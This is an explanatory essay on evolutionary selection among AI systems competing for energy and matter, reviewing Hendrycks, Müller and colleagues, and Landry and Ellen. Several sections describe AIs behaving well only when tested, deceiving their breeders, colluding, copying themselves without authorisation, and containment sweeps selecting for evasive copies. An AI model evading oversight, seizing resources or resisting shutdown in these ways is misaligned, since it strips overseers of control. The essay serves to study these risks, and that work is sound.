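# Evolutionary competition among AI systems for energy and matter

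## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals, but the definition isn't limited to living things, and some researchers expect it to act on AI systems that can copy themselves and keep themselves running. They argue that if many such systems drew on the same supplies of electricity, chips and raw material, those that took the most would make the most copies of themselves. After enough rounds of copying, they would make up nearly the whole population, regardless of what their designers had wanted.

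Proponents differ over where the selection pressure would come from. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) attributes it to competition between companies and between militaries. Other writers describe "evolvable AI", whose components and learning rules can evolve, or "substrate-needs convergence", the claim that the parts of a self-maintaining machine system undergo selection for whatever sustains and spreads them. Critics answer that people decide which AIs get copied, much as farmers decide which cattle breed, or that a capable AI could take less energy and matter than it is able to without being displaced.

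### The argument in steps

Stripped of its variations, the argument runs:

1. Some AI systems copy themselves and maintain themselves.
2. The copies differ a little, and later copies inherit the differences.
3. Energy and matter are limited, so what one system uses another cannot.
4. Types that gain more energy and matter multiply faster.
5. Types that hold back therefore dwindle as a share of the population, and may disappear.

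The conclusion is about the population of AI systems, whose mix changes because some types leave more copies than others. This can happen without any single AI becoming greedier, or wanting anything at all.

Two steps in the argument are easy to overlook. First, systems must turn resources into copies of themselves. A system that hoards electricity but never builds anything multiplies no faster than one that takes little. Second, restraint must be something that copies inherit. If an AI holds back only because its operator types in an instruction every morning, copying the AI does not copy the restraint, so selection among AIs cannot act on it.

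Self-maintenance is also a much stronger requirement than copying. A self-maintaining system secures its own energy and repairs or replaces its own parts without outside help. A program that sends its files to a second rented server has copied itself, but it still depends on people for power and spare parts. The limiting resource is the input whose scarcity caps growth. Where chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, chips are the limiting resource, and a system gains nothing by seizing more electricity.

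### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (which he called differential fitness), and fitness is heritable, so the offspring of prolific parents tend to be prolific too. While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be genetic or cultural. He applied the scheme to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as to organisms.

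Philosophers have since made the wording more precise. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, average height will increase, even if tall and short individuals have equally many offspring from then on. He also shows that counting offspring is not enough, because how quickly individuals reproduce matters too. Suppose individuals of two types each split into two, one type every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower type by about 1.41, the square root of 2. After ten days, one individual of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slower type has 32. From here on, fitness therefore means the rate at which a type multiplies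 in a given environment, counting both copying and loss.

A type's growth rate depends as much on losses as on copying. A type that adds twelve copies per hundred members each month and loses ten grows by 2%, and so does a type that adds three and loses one. Durability and self-repair matter because they reduce losses. But durability without any copying is a marginal case of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The proportions change, and he is inclined to call this a part of natural selection that is not enough on its own. Similarly, if the fragile robots in a warehouse break down and none are copied, the remaining robots are sturdier on average, but none is sturdier than the best one at the start.

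A replicator is anything whose traits largely survive copying, whether or not it does the copying itself. The file of numerical weights that training produces is a very good replicator, since computers duplicate it almost without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* contrasts replicators with "interactors", which interact with their environment as single units and so determine which replicators spread. For AI, the interactor might be the running system or the company that sells it. The distinction matters because the traits that help a company grow need not be the traits that help a program escape. Evolution does not require strict copying. On Godfrey-Smith's account, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation, which would cover a new model that learns from an older one's output.

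He also sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory. On that view, it is easy to show that AIs undergo selection, because variation, inheritance and differential fitness are arguably all present when a developer retires one model and builds the next on a more popular one. The further claim that this selection rewards taking energy and matter, and would go on doing so against the wishes of the people who do the choosing, needs its own argument. Both sides of the AI debate sometimes blur the two claims.

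### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that one type makes up 1% of a population and multiplies 2% faster per generation than the other type, which makes up the remaining 99%. The simplest way to follow them is by the ratio of fast to slow. It starts at 1 to 99, and every generation multiplies it by 1.02. After *t* generations the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.02^*t*

The fast type holds 99% of the population when this ratio reaches 99 to 1, so 1.02^*t* must equal 99 × 99. Taking logarithms gives *t* = 2 ln 99 / ln 1.02, which is about 464 generations. The fast type takes half of that time, 232 generations, to grow from 1% to 50%.

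The number of generations depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With a 10% advantage, the same takeover needs about 96 generations, and with a 0.1% advantage it needs about 9,200. Lewontin gives an extreme example from nature. In the evening primrose, pollen carrying one version of a gene outdoes pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, selection that strong would cut the weaker version's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations. The length of a generation matters just as much. If AI systems turned over once a day, 464 generations would take about fifteen months. If they turned over once a year, it would take 464 years.

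The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays at 2%, which is its weakest point as a forecast. Environments change, and some advantages shrink as their holders become common. Lewontin notes that when fitness depends on how common a type is, several types can settle into a stable mixture, as with the genes that stop tobacco plants from fertilising themselves. Without such dependence, one type eventually takes over. Anyone who expects restrained AIs to vanish therefore assumes, among other things, that being rare does not help them.

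### What scarcity adds

The argument depends less on resources being "limited" than it seems to. Lewontin held that competition for a scarce resource is "not integral" to natural selection. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The ratio above does not include supply, and the result of 464 generations is the same whether resources are plentiful or scarce, provided that scarcity affects both types equally.

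If supplies are unlimited, the slower type can keep growing in number even as its share of the population shrinks. Suppose there are 990 slow systems and 10 fast ones, the slow type grows by 1% per generation, and the fast type's growth factor is 2% larger. After 464 generations there are about 100,000 slow systems and 9.9 million fast ones. The slow type has been outcompeted in the sense that its share has fallen from 99% to about 1%, but it is about a hundred times more numerous than when it began.

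Suppose the supply supports exactly 1,000 systems. The types keep the same relative rates, but shortage cuts the total back to 1,000 each generation. After 464 generations, about ten slow systems remain. Their number then falls by almost 2% a generation, and the expected number drops below one by roughly generation 581. Since a fraction of a system can't exist, the slow type will probably go extinct, at a time that depends on chance.

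So when resources are scarce, a type of AI that loses share also falls in number. Scarcity is what matters in the long run, because supplies cannot keep pace with growth forever. A population growing at 3% per generation doubles about every 23 generations, and a hundred doublings would multiply it by 10^30. While supplies do keep pace, someone who cares only whether some restrained AIs continue to exist could be content. But the restrained AIs' share still falls exactly as it would under scarcity, which matters to anyone who cares which type controls most of the world's machinery.

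Scarcity can also change which traits are fit, so it seems less certain that limited resources favor the greediest competitors. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who let strands of RNA multiply with the help of a copying enzyme. When the building blocks ran low, a mutant appeared that copied faster than the original. The proposed explanation was that the mutant changed the enzyme's shape and made it work more efficiently. A second mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, while without it both doubled every minute. Scarcity favors whatever yields more copies from the available resource, which may mean taking a larger share or wasting less of a smaller one.

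### Three ways to get an AI that seeks resources

An AI might accumulate energy, money or computers for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution, and arguments about AI risk often don't distinguish these reasons from evolutionary pressure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates them. It treats evolutionary pressure as a product of competitive races, and flawed training objectives and calculated power-seeking as problems of controlling an individual system.

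Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and survival as means to those goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems would work out that more computers would help, and try to get them. Such calculated power-seeking requires a goal and foresight, but even an AI with no competitors could do it.

Training can also lead a system to accumulate resources without reasoning that it should. If developers reward a trading program for the size of its account, it may acquire a general habit of accumulating resources, whether or not doing so is useful. The cause is the reward, and again this can happen with only one system.

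Selection requires a population but no foresight. If a few of a thousand programs on rented servers renewed their leases and started second copies because of some quirk, most of the programs still running a year later would descend from those few. Hendrycks makes this point about what he calls selfish behaviour, which in his usage requires no intent. A liver fluke, for example, drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, without planning to.

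Giving an AI better goals addresses resource-seeking that it calculates will be useful, and correcting the reward addresses resource-seeking learned in training. Neither is enough where selection is at work. If one badly behaved system multiplies faster than a thousand well-behaved ones, its descendants will eventually make up nearly the whole population unless something removes the system or its advantage. A model's attempt to obtain more computing power during a test is not in itself evidence of selection, since the model may have had no competitors and left no copies.

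### From Butler to von Neumann

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler suggested that "subservience to the use of man" did for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. His machines relied on people for fuel, repairs and offspring, though he thought people might one day, out of self-interest, equip them to reproduce by themselves. He recommended destroying every machine immediately. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, quotes a paper of about 1867 by Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, who imagined machines that build slightly varied copies of themselves. Those that could "supply themselves most easily with fuel" would have the best chance of continuing to run.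 In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal described inhabited globes in space that reproduce and compete for sunlight and asteroid material, but he expected people to keep artificial life from evolving freely outside experiments.

None of these writers had shown that a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Everyday experience suggested otherwise, since a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could do it. One unit builds any machine from a coded description, another copies descriptions, and a controller runs the two in turn. Given a description of themselves, the three units build a second set and pass it a copy of the description. Any random change to the description passes to the offspring. A change to the part that specifies the builder, copier or controller usually makes the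 offspring sterile, but if the change is to the part that specifies some additional device, the offspring reproduces with that device altered. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann's detailed version needed about 200,000 cells on a grid, and nobody ran even a simplified one on a computer until the 1990s. The design provides copying, variation and inheritance, but not the competition for energy and matter that Marshall and Bernal had pictured, because it has no fuel or means of self-repair and von Neumann imagined his first version floating in an unlimited supply of parts.

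## The case that selection will favour AIs that take resources

Von Neumann left competition out of his design, but it is central to the argument of Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In his account, companies and armed forces compete and adopt whichever AIs help them win, and their choices determine which AIs multiply. The AIs need not fight each other for electricity, at least at first. Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He says that both claims depend on circumstances, and that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could stop the process.

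### Companies and armies as the selecting environment

The AI industry meets Lewontin's three conditions. The first is variation, and Hendrycks expects many different AIs rather than one that escapes from a laboratory and takes over, because a bank, an army and a household want different things. Heritability, which he calls retention, holds when developers copy or adjust a model, and even when they train a new one from scratch, since they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness differs because buyers drop poor products and rivals imitate good ones. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's code had spread into a competitor's product without biological reproduction.

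The points above are observations, but the claim about which traits will spread is a forecast. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks argues that a company choosing between two equally good systems is more likely to shut down the one it can remove without disrupting its operations. He also compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and has a few extra options. It may seldom use them, but they help when it does and otherwise leave it no worse off.

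The people in charge might see the danger and go ahead anyway. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons, but a 100% chance of losing the war without them. A rational commander could then accept a risk that nobody wants. Companies face a milder version of the same choice, since a firm that checks every decision its AI makes pays for staff that its competitors don't. Hendrycks expects human preferences to have less influence on which AIs survive as people check less and AIs begin to design their successors.

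His historical evidence is that developers have already traded safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted. This is decent evidence that competition can make AI less transparent, but weak evidence that it favours AIs that take more energy and matter, because a customer who pays the electricity bill has a reason to prefer an AI that uses less.

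Hendrycks treats the three conditions as enough to ensure that selection will occur, with only its strength in doubt. But even strong selection doesn't determine by itself where a population ends up. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that he cites, adds the change from some types multiplying faster to the change between parents and their offspring. Suppose the AIs in some population take, on average, 40% of the spare computing power within their reach. If greedier types multiply faster, raising the average by 2 percentage points per generation, but developers retrain each new generation to take 3 points less, the average falls by a point per generation. So his conclusion also requires that people stop correcting AIs, or correct them too weakly to offset selection.

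### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases the propagation of an individual or its kin, often at the expense of others. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother becomes ready to mate sooner and he has more offspring. An AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly too, even if it has nothing resembling a motive. AIs that help each other but not people also count as selfish, because they are helping systems that carry similar information.

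Because the definition doesn't include motive, the argument applies even to systems without goals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe the claim more psychologically, as a prediction that selection will give AIs instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and accumulating resources. Hendrycks does expect some AIs to seek power deliberately, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

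If "selfish" only meant "good at getting itself copied", selection would favour selfish AIs by definition, and a translation program that spread because people liked it would be selfish. The claim is alarming only because the definition adds "at the expense of others", and whether the fittest AIs would spread in that way depends on their environment.

Hendrycks writes in an appendix that AIs would improve their fitness by using more free energy (energy that can do work) or by having their information fill more of space and time. He doesn't predict that they would take resources without limit. He argues that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, the standard example of a runaway goal, would do badly among rivals without that obsession, and he accepts that pursuing power too far can reduce an AI's fitness. His most speculative prediction, "fitness convergence", is that once AIs can edit their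 own values, those that value anything above their own propagation would lose ground to those that don't.

### Why the usual sources of altruism might not help people

Animals often help each other. Vampire bats feed blood to group members that failed to find any that night, and worker ants never reproduce. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases and argues that if they made AIs kind at all, it would be to other AIs.

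Reciprocity works when the recipient can return the favour, or when helping earns a reputation that brings help from others. He thinks it would protect people only for as long as they have something that AIs need. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. The timing of this forecast matters a great deal, because people have plenty to trade while they own the power stations and chip factories.

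Kin selection favours helping relatives, who probably carry the same genes. The usual rule, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, is that a gene for helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* is how closely related the two are. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so giving up one offspring pays if a sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion survives the correction. Between an AI and a person *r* is roughly zero, and no benefit to the person makes up for any cost to the AI. Between two exact copies of a model *r* is 1, so selection would favour a sacrifice whenever the copy gained more than the helper lost. The rule therefore predicts unusually close cooperation among copies, which is no comfort to the people competing with them.

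Group selection, in which cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, has a similar problem. A mixed group of people and AIs would have to outperform a group of AIs alone, and he doubts that it would once people add nothing. Successful groups can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. He is also unwilling to rely on clever AIs reasoning their way to morality, because that would require moral truths that reason can discover and that turn out well for humans, and AIs that act on them.

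### The remedies and their limits

Hendrycks considers protections based on training, on an AI's internal workings and on institutions, and finds problems with each. Developers can reward good behaviour, but a system may learn to behave well only when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's cars did this, with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. Developers could also add an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, or use tools that inspect a network's internal reasoning. But an AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe would still pass an honesty check, and he expects selection to favour that kind of self-deception, as some biologists think it has in people.

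He also proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain any single AI that tried to seize power. It fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, or if its AIs collude against the people. He wants governments to regulate AI and to withhold legal rights from AIs for several decades, so that people remain free to shut them down. His most ambitious proposal is international cooperation to "extinguish competitive pressures", the only one of his proposals that addresses the cause of the selection rather than the AIs it produces.

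### Breeders and ecosystems

Three years later, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related case in the journal PNAS that relies more on biology and less on markets. They call an AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to their abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Such evolution requires multiplication, heredity, variation and selection. According to the account of the paper in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, multiplication for AI can mean that people reuse a model, deploy it more widely or combine it with another one.

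The three authors distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, producing what this account calls domesticated AI. This already happens. Programs such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions given to a language model by varying them and keeping the best. Another, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria. Whatever spreads, persists, takes resources or evades restrictions becomes more common because the environment favours it. This happened on a small scale in Tierra, a simulation in which parasitic programs evolved without anyone designing them.

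The researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they apply this specifically to AIs outcompeting people for resources. But they don't think breeding is safe, with good reason. Selecting cows for milk yield doesn't make them any better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which may help an AI deceive its breeders and escape, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute.

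Testing may not reveal that an AI is dangerous. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to the paper that today's AI is domesticated, not feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, and so can miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, but at a million requests a day it would happen about once a day.

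### Why AI might evolve faster than life

Most of the pressures the authors describe would exist however quickly AIs evolved, but the authors argue that AIs could adapt to them much faster than organisms do. One reason is that AIs can pass on what they learn. Children don't inherit their mother's ability to play the violin, but developers can write what a model has learned in use back into its weights. They can also store an improvement in an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, or merge the weights of two models and keep the strengths of both.

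AIs can also take ready-made parts from elsewhere. Bacteria often acquire resistance to an antibiotic by picking up a gene from an unrelated strain, rather than through a new mutation of their own. A language model can draw on the world's public code, and Open Forum describes how, unlike bacteria, it might predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it. Variation would then be partly deliberate. In biology, most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection takes many generations to remove variants that a competent designer would never have tried.

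Adapters, merged models and code-writing AIs already exist, but an AI that combines them in order to spread is still a forecast. The Brighter Side of News notes that the self-improving systems the paper discusses largely remain in closed test environments under human oversight. Faster evolution gives people less time to notice and intervene, but it doesn't increase the fitness of AIs that take resources. People can also use fast, directed methods, for example to breed AIs that stay within their limits.

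### Harm without malice or superintelligence

The paper's example of evolutionary success that ruined others is cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen by photosynthesis. The oxygen made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there. The cyanobacteria gained nothing from this harm, but spread because photosynthesis, which produces oxygen as waste, gave them an excellent source of energy.

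The example supports the narrow claim that a replicator can do enormous damage without intending to. The newcomers harmed the older organisms through what they released, not what they consumed, which is a kind of harm that competition for resources doesn't cover. The equivalent for AI might be waste heat, or pollution from the power plants that serve it. The case is limited as a precedent for AI because no other organism could foresee the change or do anything about it.

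A replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. The authors conclude that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, and write that "biology holds clues" to this (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Their conclusion is plausible, but a simple replicator is also easier to study and kill, and vaccination works very well against rabies.

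### Containment as a selection pressure

Suppose some AIs start copying themselves without permission and people respond by hunting them down. According to the institute's summary, the authors warn that any imperfect control will select most strongly for the ability to escape it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way, as pesticides do for resistant insects. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, so those that survive to multiply are disproportionately resistant.

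An invented example shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an AI, ten of which have a quirk that makes them harder to detect. Each month a sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold. After three months, the evasive copies outnumber the ordinary ones.

| After month | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
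|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 100,000 | 50 | about 100,000 |
| 2 | about 10,000 | 250 | about 10,250 |
| 3 | about 1,000 | 1,250 | about 2,250 |
| 4 | about 100 | 6,250 | about 6,350 |

For three months the sweeps appear to work, because the total number of copies falls by more than 99%. By the fourth month, 98% of the copies are evasive and their number is growing fivefold each month.

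Control doesn't have to be perfect in this example, though. If the sweeps caught 95% of the evasive copies, their number would halve each month. They would outlast the ordinary copies, but both types would still die out. Control works if people remove copies faster than the best evader can replace them. Similarly, vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching every person. The warning about selection is strongest where copying is easy, evasive variants already exist and a failed sweep gives the survivors time to improve.

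They recommend acting earlier, by keeping the "reproduction" of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete". The Brighter Side of News reports that a person would have to approve any step by which an AI deploys itself or moves onto its own servers. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from, and reviewers would check them before they spread. They also want routine tests that penalise deception. These tests are imperfect, and a regulator who kept only the AIs that passed would be selecting for the ability to pass, much as emissions tests favoured Volkswagen cars designed to pass them.

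A rule about replication also needs a test for when it applies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to govern with. They call for measurable thresholds at which a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. For instance, if a company lets an AI agent launch temporary copies of itself to divide up a job, then deletes every copy when the job ends, it has allowed replication but perhaps not heredity.

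The authors present their scenario as a future one, because AI systems still depend on people for maintenance and deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but they add that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution".

### Whether selection alone is enough

The institute says in its summary that the danger needs no special circumstances to arise, because people and AIs share resources and an efficient replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". But sharing resources is itself a circumstance, and the argument depends on which resources are shared. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data. An AI can copy a dataset without removing the original, but electricity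 and processor time taken by one user are unavailable to others.

If AIs don't share a limiting resource, selection favours fast copying and durability, which take nothing from others. When they do share one, any type's growth leaves less for the rest, but selection still might not favour seizing resources. Suppose electricity limits copying, and a greedy type increases its supply by 30% by using a tenth of it to seize more. It then has 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times as much electricity for copying as a restrained type. A type that seizes nothing but needs 20% less electricity per copy can make 1.25 times as many copies as the restrained type, so it outcompetes the greedy one.

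Proponents have two good answers. First, a system can both use resources efficiently and seize more of them, and a type with both advantages would make about 1.46 times as many copies as the restrained type. Second, a population of more efficient systems can still use all the available power, because it will grow larger. If 1,000 megawatts are available, systems that need one megawatt each will grow in number to 1,000, and systems that need 0.8 megawatts each will grow to 1,250, using all the power in both cases.

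The "sooner or later" in this argument depends on exponential growth. The world generates an average of roughly 3.5 million megawatts of electricity. A population of AIs that drew one megawatt and kept doubling would need all of it after 22 doublings, even if no system took more than its designers had intended. It would get that far only if the AIs could keep obtaining chips and buildings at the same pace, and if nobody with the power to cut off their electricity did so.

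## The case that self-maintenance alone creates the pressure

Unlike Hendrycks and Müller's group, who both start from many competing AIs, Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, starts from one. He concludes that even if this AI had no rivals and its goals suited people perfectly, it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, because selection would act on its parts. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, explains it in *The Control Problem* (2023). Will Petillo condensed it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), and Ellen checked the result. They call it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a system runs on.

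*Substrate Needs Convergence* (Petillo, 2024) limits the argument to AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, one that can do without people. In Ellen's terms, an economy that had automated every job from mining to repair would qualify, even if nobody thought of it as a single AI.

### From worn parts to expansion

Every physical part eventually fails, so a system must make replacements to last. This means running mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. The replacements will differ from the originals. Petillo lists several sources of variation: a cosmic ray flips a bit, the system learns new code, a factory assembles hardware in a new arrangement, or an old component behaves differently because the components around it have changed.

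Some of these changes have side effects that help the changed part persist or spread. Suppose a single AI runs a thousand automated factories, and the program that schedules repairs in one of them learns to overestimate wear slightly. The program orders more spare parts than the factory needs, and the factory breaks down less often. If the AI copies settings from its most reliable factories to the others, the overestimate will spread, and the whole system will use more metal and electricity. The AI's goals haven't changed, and no part of it has planned to expand.

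A central controller could notice and correct some changes of this kind, but Landry and his colleagues argue that it couldn't notice them all. Its sensors sample a small part of the world, its models simplify, and its corrections have side effects. Selection acts on any effect that changes how long a part lasts or how often the system copies it, whether or not the controller measures that effect, so the variants the controller can't recognise multiply while it removes the others.

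The final steps of the argument lead from expansion to extinction. People need moderate temperatures, oxygen and water. Making silicon chips takes heat and chemicals that would kill us, and Ellen expects machines to do best with little oxygen or water. As the system's side effects accumulated, the planet would come to suit machines rather than life. People have a reason to stop damaging their environment because they suffer for it, but machines would have no comparable reason.

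The claim that machines and life are incompatible is weaker than Petillo suggests by calling it "non-controversial". Ellen stresses that hardware tolerates a wider range of conditions than bodies do. Machines could then survive where we couldn't, but they could also work where we live, as data centres do now. A chip factory keeps most of its heat and toxic chemicals indoors. The danger would have to come from so many factories and power plants that they crowded out farmland or overheated the planet. Extinction therefore depends on expansion continuing uncorrected for a long time.

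### Selection without goals or rivals

Ellen contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, in which the AI itself plans to gather resources. Selection works outside the AI's planning, so better goals wouldn't have helped in the factory example.

Natural selection needs a population, and Petillo argues that even a single AI contains one, made up of its components. Cells in a human body can similarly compete with each other, as they do in cancer. Lewontin applied his conditions to cells and molecules as well as organisms, so a single AI isn't exempt in principle.

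Its parts would still have to meet those conditions, and inheritance is the hardest to meet. If a scratch happens to make a pump last longer, the replacement won't have the scratch, because the factory builds every pump from the same stored drawing. Wear produces plenty of variation, but most of it disappears with the worn part. A change can be inherited only if it gets into something the system copies, such as a drawing, a piece of learned code or the settings of a production line. Designers could remove much of the heritable variation that selection needs by keeping all copying in one place and not letting individual parts influence it, but this would make the system less adaptable. A system that never changed its designs in response to experience would struggle with ores, weather and breakdowns that its designers hadn't foreseen, which is why Ellen restricts his claim to machinery that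 learns.

One commenter on *The Control Problem* argues that an AI with good goals and no rivals would foresee this danger and make sure that its own decisions, not selection, determined what happened. Another commenter, discussing *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, argues that if people can work out that such an AI would eventually turn on them, the AI can work it out too, and could shut itself down first. One reply is that the AI might have other goals that give it a reason to keep running. That is true of many possible AIs, but it drops the assumption that this one's goals were good. A better reply is Ellen's own. He doubts that the AI could carry out its decision, because it can't track all the effects it would have to prevent. The argument then depends on how well a system can control its own parts.

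### Tumours and immune systems

Bodies are fairly good at restraining their own cells. A human body contains trillions of cells, and any of them would leave more descendants, for a while, if it divided without limit. Cells have internal limits on division, and the immune system destroys many of the cells that escape those limits. Elephants have far more cells than people but die of cancer less often, probably partly because they have extra copies of a tumour-suppressing gene. This counts against Ellen's claim that adding components makes a system worse at tracking what its components do. Adding components may have that effect if the checks stay the same, but the checks can also improve.

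Petillo grants that an AI might suppress runaway parts better or worse than a body suppresses cancer. He thinks this affects how likely the scenario is, but he aims only to show that it is plausible. Ellen, however, argues that immune systems evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, whereas a safeguard that holds machinery back for the sake of people makes the machinery less fit. He compares such a safeguard to a faulty immune system that attacks useful gut bacteria, and predicts, "It will get selected out."

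This reply works much better for AIs with rivals. Among a hundred competing AIs, those without the safeguard might grow faster and displace the rest. A lone AI has no such competitor, so its safeguard can disappear only if its own parts evade or disable it despite the controller's efforts to stop them. That could happen, but it is harder than Ellen's comparison suggests. The single AI is also the case that distinguishes his theory from the ones in the previous section.

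Ellen's best evidence that small things can defeat large, clever ones is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that he says 30% of people carry. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, which helps the parasite reach its next host. However, unlike a rat, which can't inspect its own brain, a machine could at least partly inspect its own code. A lone AI has one serious disadvantage compared with animals. When a tumour kills an elephant, the tumour dies too, and the other elephants carry on, but if a lone AI lost control of its parts, there would be no healthy AI left to take over.

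### Copying a goal without error

Selection can't act without variation, and digital systems can suppress variation far better than living ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an AI could copy and check its goals almost without error.

A simple calculation shows how powerful the method is. Suppose an AI stores its goals as a trillion bits, in seven separate places. Each bit in each place has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day, and every evening the AI restores each bit to whatever the majority of copies contain. It loses a bit only if at least four of the seven copies flip on the same day. There are 35 ways to choose four copies from seven, so the chance is about

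35 × (10^−6)^4 = 3.5 × 10^−23

For a trillion bits, that comes to roughly one uncorrected error every 80 million years. With nine copies, it would be about one every 20 trillion years.

Ellen accepts that engineers can correct errors in bits very reliably, but denies that this protects the purpose the bits serve. He raises a real difficulty with learning. A majority vote can restore an old file, but it can't establish whether a new piece of learned code is an improvement or the start of a harmful drift. He points out that backups work well in aircraft because aircraft software isn't constantly changing, whereas an AI that learns continually and deliberately changes its own code.

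The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. If the original contains a flaw, all seven copies will have it, so the vote won't detect it. Ellen cites work in which someone who controls the random numbers at the start of training can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. This shows that harmful structure can hide in a network, but not that blind variation would produce it, since an adversary plants the trigger deliberately. Ellen adds that effects can escape into the world while the check is running, and that the checker must itself change to keep up with new code.

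These replies show that an AI could preserve its goals perfectly and still act in ways that don't serve them, but not that the gap between its goals and its behavior must grow. The AI could keep an unaltered early version of itself to judge the current version's behavior. The early version might not understand a world that had changed a great deal, but it would be unaffected by any drift that had happened since.

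### Cattle in India

Restraint can also last without perfect copying. A commenter on *The Control Problem* gives the example of cows in India. Hindus could eat them and have had thousands of years to change their minds, but most have not. The commenter suggests that a machine civilisation might likewise have a culture that protects living things.

Ellen answers that Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows need almost the same environment as people, so what people do to stay alive tends to suit cows too. Ellen adds that some people in India slaughter or export cattle, and that people stop growing at adult size, whereas machinery that gained by consuming its surroundings could keep adding parts.

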